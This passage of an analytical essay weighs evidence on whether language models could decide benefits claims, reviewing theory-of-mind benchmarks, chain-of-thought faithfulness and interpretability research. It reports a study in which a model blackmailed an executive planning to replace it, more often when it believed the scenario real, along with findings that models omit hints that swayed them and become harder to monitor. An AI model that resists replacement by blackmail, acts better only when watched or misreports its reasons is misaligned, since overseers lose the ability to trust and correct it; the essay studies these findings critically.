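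Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A representative sample of 299 American adults read pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. People had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Participants first rated the passages without knowing that a machine was involved, and gave GPT-4's higher ratings on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants did so more often than expected by chance.

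GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the detection test, and Aharoni's team suggest that it may have failed because its answers seemed too good. An employer who wants moral judgment should care much more about the comparative test, since unusually good reasoning would not disqualify a human benefits officer.

GPT-4's competitors weren't professional moralists, though, so they may have been easy to beat. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with answers from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. People rated the model's advice slightly higher, which makes it hard to dismiss the first result as a product of weak competition.

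A more serious difficulty, as with Volokh's panel, is that the raters may have been rewarding good writing. They also saw only one answer to each problem, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would have condemned the same act if the culprit had been charming or had written in bad English. The ratings are good evidence that the model knows which moral reasons people find convincing. Deciding whether to refuse someone takes more than that knowledge, though an officer does need it to write a decent refusal letter.

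### Popcorn in a bag marked chocolate

Tests of theory of mind come closer to the officer's problem because they measure whether someone can work out what another person believes. Developmental psychologists designed the standard ones for children. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 task, a child sees a character put an object in one place and leave, and then sees the object moved somewhere else. The experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. Young children point to where the object is now, but between the ages of four and six, most start pointing to where the character left it.

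Another version uses a misleading label. Suppose Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, its label says "chocolate", and she can't see through it. To say what Sam thinks is inside, one has to set aside what one knows and consider what she has to go on:

1. The bag contains popcorn.
2. Sam can't see the popcorn.
3. She can read the label, and has no reason to doubt it.
4. So she believes the bag contains chocolate.

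If the bag is made of clear plastic and everything else stays the same, the second step is no longer true and the answer reverses. Sam can see the popcorn, so she believes the bag contains popcorn and presumably thinks somebody has mislabelled it.

Cases like the clear bag also come up in a benefits office. A claimant who left a plain brown envelope on the pile may not have known what was in it. If the words "final reminder" showed through a window in the envelope, it is harder to believe that she didn't know.

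These items started a dispute that is now mostly over. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, posted a paper suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. Later that month Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied with altered items, including the clear bag. GPT-3.5 often gave the answers that were correct for the original items. In the version he published in 2024, Kosinski used forty new tasks with matched controls in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. James Strachan and colleagues reported the same year that GPT-4 matched or beat adults on false beliefs, irony and hints, but did worse at recognising a faux pas.

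Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report a later finding that complicates Ullman's. Pi and colleagues examined the models' errors on Ullman's altered items, and many seemed to come from failing to infer facts about the objects rather than failing to represent beliefs. For example, a model that has only read about clear plastic may not conclude that Sam can see through it. When the researchers spelled out such consequences, many of the errors disappeared.

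This defence is fair when the models are treated as subjects for psychologists, but it would reassure claimants less. Officers misjudge what a claimant knew because they miss a practical fact, such as that her phone was too old to run the app, and seldom because they have forgotten that people can hold false beliefs. A program that understood beliefs very well but knew little about phones would make the same mistake.

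### Better scores on harder tests

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds, in Chinese and English. Llama 2 models from 2023 got about half the questions right, while the best models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%. On the kinds of question used in earlier benchmarks, average scores across all 22 models were near the maximum, so those questions can now hardly distinguish one good model from another.

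The models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. They did worst on perception, with a median score of about 20%. This category includes working out what somebody else can see from where they are. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. To score lower than that, the models must have favoured particular wrong answers, perhaps ones based on their own view of the scene instead of the other person's, unless some of the official answers are doubtful. Tong and colleagues attribute the low scores to a weakness at taking other viewpoints. They also told the models to answer with only a letter, which left little scope to work out the layout of a room step by step.

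This pattern would be strange in a person. Tong and colleagues suggest that it may be an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for small children are often hard for machines. One of their tasks comes from research on toddlers, who can learn that an adult enjoys food the toddlers themselves find disgusting. The models averaged only about 60% on it. In the benefits office, such a program might write movingly about the claimant's grief but misjudge whether she could have seen the letter while she was at her father's bedside.

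There is also reason to be cautious about the top of the table. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, generated most of the questions from the researchers' examples. The researchers revised or discarded questions where its answers disagreed with the human annotators'. This probably removed many bad questions, but it may also have removed some that GPT-5.1 simply got wrong.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could influence beliefs rather than just answer questions about them. The models had to give other characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects, without talking to anyone. For example, to make Ava believe that a patient's chart is in the drawer when it is really in the cupboard, the model can send her into the room, put the chart in the drawer while she watches, send her out, and then move it to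 the cupboard. Harder goals concern beliefs about beliefs, such as making Liam think that Ava thinks the chart is in the drawer.

These 600 tasks were set in places such as a hotel, a hospital and a military base. Forty people who had passed two simple screening tasks did fifteen each, using a click-and-drag display instead of text. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only one of six models to beat the human group. Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for safety. It may be a modest one, since they also point out that producing a false belief takes the extra work of keeping the character from seeing the truth.

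The models also answered ordinary questions about the same scenarios. GPT-5 did about as well when it had to act as when it only had to answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks with false beliefs, the odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act. So a model can correctly answer questions about what each character believes and still be bad at using that information, and anyone who tested it for an office only with questions wouldn't find out.

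The simulated people are very simple, however. They do nothing unless the model moves them, and they form beliefs only from what they see happen. A program could do well by recording who was in which room and when. Real claimants also believe things because a cousin told them, because they half remember a leaflet, or because the alternative is too frightening.

### Right answers that mean less than they seem to

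In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Yi-Long Lu and colleagues trained small models on theory-of-mind questions in different ways. Some of the smallest became accurate while their written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Models trained on correct answers often did as well as models rewarded for reasoning their way to them, even on other benchmarks. Lu and colleagues concluded that current benchmarks may be solvable without explicit, human-like simulation of mental states.

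Most adults answer the popcorn question without writing anything down, and nobody infers that they ignored Sam's beliefs. The small models might also have tracked beliefs internally without making them explicit. A score can't show whether they did, and scores can mislead in several known ways.

The simplest explanation for a high score is that the model has seen the questions. Strachan's team used many well-known items, and Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen them, with their answers, during training. Zhuang Chen's team avoided this problem by writing new questions. GPT-4 still scored well above chance on these, but about ten percentage points below people.

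Even new questions can allow a *shortcut*, a surface feature that lets a test-taker answer correctly without the ability being tested. In the story of the moved object, the character always looks where the object was first, so a test-taker could get full marks by naming the first place in the story, without knowing what a belief is. Kosinski's controls block this shortcut because in some of them the character sees the move. Other shortcuts are harder to spot. The models tested on CogToM did better at tracking what a reader knows than at a task about people who each perceive an object through a single sense, and Tong and colleagues suspect that the models had picked up stylistic cues from explanatory writing. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, finds that most researchers have been sceptical of theory of mind in language models, and passes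 on advice to study it in complex, open-ended settings, where shortcuts are rarer.

A test can also measure one thing in people and something else in a machine. Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is named after. GPT-4, for example, had trouble with questions about faux pas. In one story, a woman has just bought curtains for her new house, and a visitor tells her that they are horrible and she should get new ones. People say the visitor didn't know that the curtains were new, but GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. When Strachan's team asked instead whether it was more likely that the visitor knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered very well. Llama 2 had beaten people on the original questions, but further tests indicated that it tended to say that characters didn't know, whether or not they did.

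So the same test measured social understanding in adults, reluctance to commit in GPT-4 and something like a fixed habit in Llama 2. Reluctance to commit is a fault in an officer, who has to decide claims on incomplete evidence. But it needs a different remedy from a failure to understand people, and here rewording the question was enough.

Exams, like job interviews, are weaker evidence about a program than about a person, as Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A few questions are enough to test a student only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and machines may misunderstand them in others. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they then had to say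 whether something was an example of a concept they had just defined, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (the paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, where 1 is equivalent to guessing). They also often failed to write or edit examples correctly. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

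These models are from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the benefits office, a program with this fault might explain good cause perfectly and then refuse the claim because the form was twelve days late.

Alon and colleagues report that Geoff Bird, a psychologist at Oxford, told their workshop to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks. He sees the core of theory of mind as working out how a person's traits carry over from one situation to another. Most standard test items can't measure this because their characters, like Sam, have no past. The claimant has a file going back years, and one of the first things an officer would want to know is whether she usually answers her letters.

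### Whether altered questions trip people too

People fail altered questions too, though critics often treat such a failure in a model as proof that it never understood the original. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson showed in 1981 that most people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, say two, even though they know it was Noah. GPT-3.5's mistake with the clear bag closely resembles this one. In both cases, the question looks familiar and gets the usual answer before the details are checked.

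Adults also make mistakes about other people's perspectives. Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr (2003) had people move objects around a set of shelves on the instructions of someone sitting on the other side, who couldn't see into some of the compartments. Most participants reached at least once for an object that the speaker couldn't have known was there. Nobody concluded that they lacked a theory of mind, because people can have one and not always use it, as tired officers can.

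That argues against making much of a few errors, but people may still make fewer of them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles in an ordinary alphabet and in a shuffled one. With the shuffled alphabet, people's scores stayed high while the models' scores dropped sharply. Other researchers replied that the models had trouble counting through the unfamiliar alphabet, not with the analogy the puzzle was meant to test. Pi's point about clear plastic is similar.

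Slater and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on beliefs. Moving the same goal from a hotel to a military base shouldn't change who believes what, and the move affected people's results less than any model's, including GPT-5's. Forty screened volunteers can't represent everybody, and they worked with pictures while the models worked with text. Still, the result suggests that the best model could outperform people on average and yet make mistakes because of details that people ignore. Claimants would then face fewer mistakes overall, but those mistakes would be harder to foresee.

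### Recognising a test

The results of all these tests carry over to real use only if a model behaves the same way there. It might not if it can tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random item of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the one from a test the higher rating about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study reached 92%.

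Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, reports a worrying case where it may have. The researchers put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in an invented company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and didn't control what it believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. Even so, anyone who had seen only the runs where it suspected a test would have thought it much safer than it was.

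Human officials also write more carefully when they know they are being audited. But their managers have usually seen their work on ordinary days too, while a program's buyers may have only test results. Theory-of-mind items are especially easy to recognise as tests, because they feature things like bags of popcorn, characters without surnames and four neat answer options. A real claimant's file is messier, and may have a coffee stain or two spellings of her name.

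## Whether a machine's stated reasons are the ones it acts on

If test results may not carry over to real claims, an office could look instead at the reasons a program gives when it decides those claims. Suppose it refuses the late form and gives as its reason that anyone who found time to renew her car insurance could have opened her post. If that is why it refused, the claimant knows what to dispute on appeal. She can point out that she needed the car to reach the hospital, and the decision ought to change. But if the program refused because an earlier officer had once refused her, that argument won't help, because the insurance played no part in the decision.

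Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be correct and well argued, so Volokh's panel might accept one. Faithfulness matters much more to the claim in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that machine decisions have no rationale. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has a strong case if a program's stated reasons don't affect its decisions, but if they do, he will find it harder to maintain that the program merely follows correlations.

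Many recent models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Developers train models to produce it because it improves the answers, and they also read it to check for misbehaviour. The claimant would normally see only the answer, in her case the written decision, but either the chain of thought or the decision could be unfaithful.

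### Planting a hint

It is usually hard to know what really influenced a model, so researchers plant an influence themselves. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, and others have since refined the method. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used it on multiple-choice exam questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
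3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The main study of reasoning models is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. Models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

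Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them:

7,161 / 10,276 = 0.70.

The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and he counted more things as an acknowledgment.

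The results depend a great deal on how researchers count. For his main figures, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also tried a method that first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
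|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the professor. A model might write that the professor favours C and that it will work the problem out for itself, then arrive at C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a stricter judge might not. A single figure for how honest models are about their reasons would therefore be misleading.

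Both methods still found many unacknowledged hints. The hint about an earlier answer is the most worrying for the benefits office, because real files contain many earlier decisions. A program might follow an earlier refusal and then write new reasons for it, as if it had assessed the claim independently.

These rates cover only the cases where a hint changed the answer, about a third of the 29,880 runs with a hint in words. According to Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, the hint changed the answer and the model didn't acknowledge it in 3,115 of the 29,880, or about one in ten. Leaving out the hint also doesn't make the other stated reasons false. An officer might believe a claimant both because her dates match the hospital's and because she sounds respectable. If the officer mentions only the dates, the stated reason is true but incomplete.

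The hints also complicate Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument. A professor's opinion is a sensible reason for choosing an answer, and it easily meets Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low standard. A model that follows that opinion without mentioning it has a reason but misreports it.

### What the claimant would get to read

A model's written decision may leave out more than its reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of cases, in both texts in 32%, in neither in 12%, and only in the answer in fewer than 1%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases. Its reasoning contained such words in 93% of them, but its answers never did.

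A keyword search misses paraphrases and can count a word like "source" even when it has nothing to do with the hint. Young asked the models to pick an option, not to write a judgment, so some answers may have been too short to mention anything. Even so, an office that kept only the program's decisions would lose much of the evidence about how it reached them.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, partly by asking logically opposed questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments didn't come from an honest comparison. An office could run the same test on real files, which have no planted hints, by asking whether the claimant had good cause and, in a separate session,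 whether she lacked it.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a way to check a model's explanation. Researchers change the factors given as decisive in the explanation and see whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, if the program's stated reason for a decision is the car insurance, the office can delete the insurance from the file and run the program again.

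### When the reasoning does some work

A model might need its written reasoning to reach the answer, as most people need pencil and paper for long division. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or putting mistakes in it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that part of the reasoning. How often the answer changed varied a good deal between tasks.

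According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), later work suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't perform well without it. Otherwise it can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly finds that the causal role of reasoning depends on how difficult the task is.

In the benefits office, a program probably needs its written working to calculate what someone is owed after four changes of address and two part-time jobs, and a clerk could check it anyway. The program may not need any written working to judge whether a claimant who spent a month at a deathbed should be excused for leaving a letter unopened. If it doesn't, its explanations would be least reliable on that second question, where the claimant most needs a true one.

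OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and calls for ways of checking models that go beyond reading it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it. OpenAI's main concern is catching misbehaviour, and much of its evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A benefits office wouldn't tell the model to do that, but it would face the same difficulty if it relied on the written reasoning to find out why claims failed.

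### Tracing a belief about a drink

Some researchers study what happens inside a model instead of its written reasoning. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment and updates the list through a series of layers. Researchers can save these numbers while the model processes one text, paste them into the same place while it processes another, and see how the answer is affected.

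Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with very short stories, mainly on Meta's model Llama-3-70B. In a story of this kind, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The answer to the same question is now "tea".

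They hypothesized that the model finds the answer in two stages. It first identifies the relevant drink by its place in the story, and then looks up what that drink was. For Carla's cup, the first stage gives "the second drink" in the original story and "the first drink" in the other.

Researchers can test the hypothesis by taking the numbers from the second story at the point where the model is about to answer, and pasting them into the original story. If the hypothesis is right, doing this late in the process, after the model has looked up the drink, should change the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Doing it earlier should transfer only the instruction to fetch the first drink. The answer should then be "beer", the first drink in the original story, even though neither story's own answer is beer.

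That is what they found. When they pasted the numbers in at layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. When they pasted them in after layer 56, it changed to "tea". If the numbers simply contained the answer to the second story, the answer would have changed to "tea" every time, so the result is good evidence for the two stages.

They also added sentences saying whether one character could see what the other was doing, and told the model to answer "unknown" if a character couldn't know. They then took the model's internal representation of one of these sentences from a story where the character could see, and put it into a story where she couldn't. The answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This is closer to the officer's problem, because the claimant's excuse depends partly on whether she had seen the letter.

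However, the stories are very simple, and Prakash and colleagues analysed only 80 examples at a time, all of which the model already answered correctly. When a story doesn't say who can see what, the model could answer correctly by tracking who filled which container, as a stock-control program might. Prakash and colleagues also warn against taking the results as evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience.

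The experiment still undermines the weakest step in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument, his assumption that no description of a program above the level of statistics could be true, because one such description predicted an answer that nobody would otherwise have expected. On a model-based account of understanding, this is the right sort of evidence for understanding. But it doesn't show that a model treats anything as a reason for a decision, because working out what Carla believes is a different task from deciding whether her belief excuses her.

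### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

Researchers often find out what a model represents by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, showed models short videos of two characters moving between three rooms, where a closed door blocked a character's view. Using parts of a model's internal activity, probes could detect whether a statement matched what a character would believe.

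This result alone is a correlation. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, just as a hospital letter can sit in a claimant's file without affecting the officer's decision. Li and his co-authors therefore altered the most informative parts of the model and report that its answers about beliefs improved.

Anthropic's researchers made the difference between the two kinds of evidence especially clear in a study of the company's own Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). For every word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They could then list the words whose patterns were most active at any moment, including words the model never writes.

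In one experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and a pattern for "spider" is active inside it beforehand, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper compares a pattern that merely reflects a decision made elsewhere to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Replacing such a pattern wouldn't change the answer, but when the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

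The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "ant" pattern already contained a bit of "6", they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers, before the model had worked out the answer.

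Another experiment shows how a correlation can mislead. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" was active inside the model whatever the task. When the researchers replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When they made the same replacement and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word was active during both tasks but affected only the choice of author.

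The pattern for "bereavement" could likewise be active inside the program while it refuses the late form for some other reason. To find out whether the pattern affected the decision, someone would have to remove it and see whether the decision changed.

The method has limits that matter for such an office. The swaps failed in at least three cases out of ten. The method's basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss a two-word concept like "good cause". The patterns also account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of what a model does, such as writing grammatically, doesn't depend on them. Anyone who relied on the list of active words could therefore miss a prejudice that worked automatically.

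Gurnee and colleagues were also studying their own employer's product, though outsiders have begun to examine the work. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Gurnee and colleagues' paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the paper was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

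The researchers also used the method on the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, which had left open whether suspecting a test made a model behave better. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in this scenario, and patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active early on. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model blackmailed in some runs. The suppression may have disturbed other things too, but this is considerably better evidence that suspecting a test can improve a model's behaviour.

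In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a related technique to describe a model's internal steps in words as it writes each part of its reasoning. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning and show where it goes wrong. If this works on cases like the late form, an office might be able to check a machine's explanation instead of having to either trust it or ignore it.

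### The reasons people give

People also give reasons other than the ones they acted on. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

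Nisbett and Wilson thought people often work out a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one. In several of their studies, people who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) objected that position may have mattered only because shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. A shopper who said she chose the last pair because it felt best might then have described her reason accurately, without knowing why it felt best.

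Choice-blindness experiments are harder to explain away. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a person the photograph she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. People usually didn't notice, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. In a 2012 version, the researchers secretly reversed some of the moral statements people had rated a few minutes earlier. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

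These experiments show that people can invent reasons fluently and sincerely, but not how often they do it when nobody is tricking them. An officer who has spent an hour on a file may remember more of her thinking than someone who has glanced at two faces.

The best-known evidence about judges is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners got a favourable ruling about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the judges had eaten. Many people concluded that judges are harsher when hungry, though no judge would give hunger as a reason for refusing parole.

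Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, usually came last. Danziger's team answered that the effect remained when they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, and showed with simulations that part of the decline would appear if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break. Judges weren't assigned at random to eat or go hungry, so the study, like a probe, found a pattern but couldn't establish what caused it.

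Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes appeal is much better evidence, because chance determined which defendant each judge saw. It is nearly a hint experiment on people, and none of the judges acknowledged the hint. The models in Young's experiments were more candid than the judges, though there were few judges and their case was very different from an exam question.

It would be unfair to bar a machine from office because its explanations sometimes omit what influenced it, since hardly any human judge would meet that standard. For the same reason, Ebrahimi Afrouzi cannot demand that the stated reasons always be the real ones unless he is willing to disqualify many human judges too.

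Human officers' stated reasons aren't always the ones they act on, so a program's needn't always be either. But that doesn't excuse a program whose stated reasons usually have nothing to do with its decisions, because even a judge who is sometimes swayed by charm generally responds to the arguments she writes about. Hidden influences on a program can also affect far more claimants than those on one officer, and people know less about them.

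An office that uses a machine also has less excuse for not finding out which reasons decided a case. Each judge in the war-crimes experiment saw only one version of the appeal, so no one knows which of them would have ruled differently on the other defendant. If the claimant suspects that an old refusal decided her case, the office can check by running the program again without that refusal, as in Volokh's remedy.

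## What would count as passing

An office that can rerun a program with one fact changed can check a suspicious refusal, and with a few hundred prepared cases it could also test the program before giving it the job. But people who disagree about machine officials would also disagree about how much a good result should count, and some wouldn't accept any result.

### Who would accept a pass

On the view that doing the job well is enough, a program passes if its opinions persuade a blind panel and get the facts right at least as often as the officers' opinions do. Volokh (2019) defends this view against the legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who argued that an AI can't truly follow rules because it has had no childhood and takes no part in the social practices that give rules their meaning. He answers that "rule-following is as rule-following does". No exam could satisfy Kerr and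 Mathen, because they object to the program's history rather than its decisions.

No exam result could satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi either, since he thinks decisions must rest on reasons and objects even to a machine with a perfect record. But an exam can test a narrower worry, that the program is like the recruit who asks only what her supervisor would say. Suppose the office has wrongly refused depressed claimants for years. The testers could include cases where the regulation and the medical evidence plainly support such a claimant. A program that only predicts the supervisor will refuse her, while one that goes by the purpose of the exception will accept her form.

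People who think an official must share the life of those judged would give different answers depending on why they think experience matters. If it matters because of what it teaches, a program that notices what experienced officials notice should pass. If it matters in itself, no decision the program makes could show that it qualifies. Role-reversibility requires that the official could also be judged, so a machine could meet it only if the law and the machine's situation changed. The Nation objects that robot judges compute and don't deliberate. If everything a computer does is computing, and computing can never be deliberating, no answer from a computer could be evidence that it deliberates.

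An objection to a machine holding office may be a good one even if no exam result could answer it. For example, a twelve-year-old is too young to vote, however well they do on a test. But anyone who holds such an objection should say so before the exam, because otherwise the developers will keep improving the machine's scores when the objection was never about scores.

### Hospital or holiday

In an exam for the missed-deadline office, testers might write 300 pairs of cases (all numbers here are invented), with the two cases in each pair differing in a single fact. In 150 pairs, that fact should change the decision. For example, the claimant spent the month in hospital in one case and on holiday in the other. In the other 150, the differing fact should not matter, such as whether the claimant's name is Karen Whitfield or Fatima Noor. The program decides each case in a separate session, so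 it can't compare the two.

Suppose it accepts the good excuse and refuses the bad one in 138 of the relevant pairs, and changes its decision in 9 of the irrelevant ones:

138 / 150 = 92% and 9 / 150 = 6%.

The office needs both figures. A program that accepted every form would never change its decision because of a name, but it would score zero on the excuses. A program that tossed a coin for each case would change its decision in about half the pairs of each kind.

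The nine changes need a closer look. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get different decisions on different days. The testers should therefore run some identical files twice. If the decision changes in about 6% of those as well, the names probably had nothing to do with it, though claimants could then complain that their rent depends partly on luck. If identical files almost always get the same decision, the direction of the nine changes matters. Suppose Fatima Noor lost every time. If the names were irrelevant, each change would be equally likely to favor either woman, and the chance that all nine would favor the same one is

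2 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/256.

Nine cases would then be strong evidence of prejudice, even though 6% looks like a small number.

Whoever writes the pairs has to decide which facts matter, so the exam contains a partial theory of excuses. In their framework for machine understanding, Chen and colleagues ask whether this brings the two main accounts of understanding closer together. An ability-based test of this kind depends on someone specifying what is relevant, and that is much of what a proponent of a model-based account would look for inside the machine. The testers don't need a complete law of good excuses, though. They only need to agree, for each pair, whether a particular fact should make a difference.

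### The same excuses in other words

The program could have reached 92% just by matching words. People who were in hospital write "ward", "surgery" and "discharged", while people who were on holiday write "flight", "hotel" and "beach". A program that accepted forms with the first set of words and refused those with the second would do very well without understanding why a hospital stay is an excuse.

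To find out, the testers retell the excuses without their usual words. Both claimants now write that they spent five weeks in a bed by the window and didn't leave until the 30th. One had a tube in her arm and wasn't allowed to leave sooner, while the other had the sea outside and couldn't bring herself to leave. An officer could easily tell which of them had an excuse.

Suppose the program now gets only 82 of the 150 pairs right (55%). The claimants' circumstances are the same as before, so in at least 56 pairs the program's earlier success depended on the wording. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95% interval around the new figure runs from about 47% to 63%.

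The program may still have understood something, despite this result. If it had only been counting words, it would have found none of the words it was looking for and treated both cases in nearly every pair alike, so it must have used other information too. But it relied far too much on counting words. Claimants with professional advisers would soon learn which words to use, and the others would lose money for describing their lives in their own way.

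### Officers, new excuses and the claimant's questions

Retelling the excuses may have made them harder for everybody, so officers should take the exam too. The two cases in a pair should go to different officers, as in the war-crimes experiment, because an officer who saw both would notice what the testers were doing.

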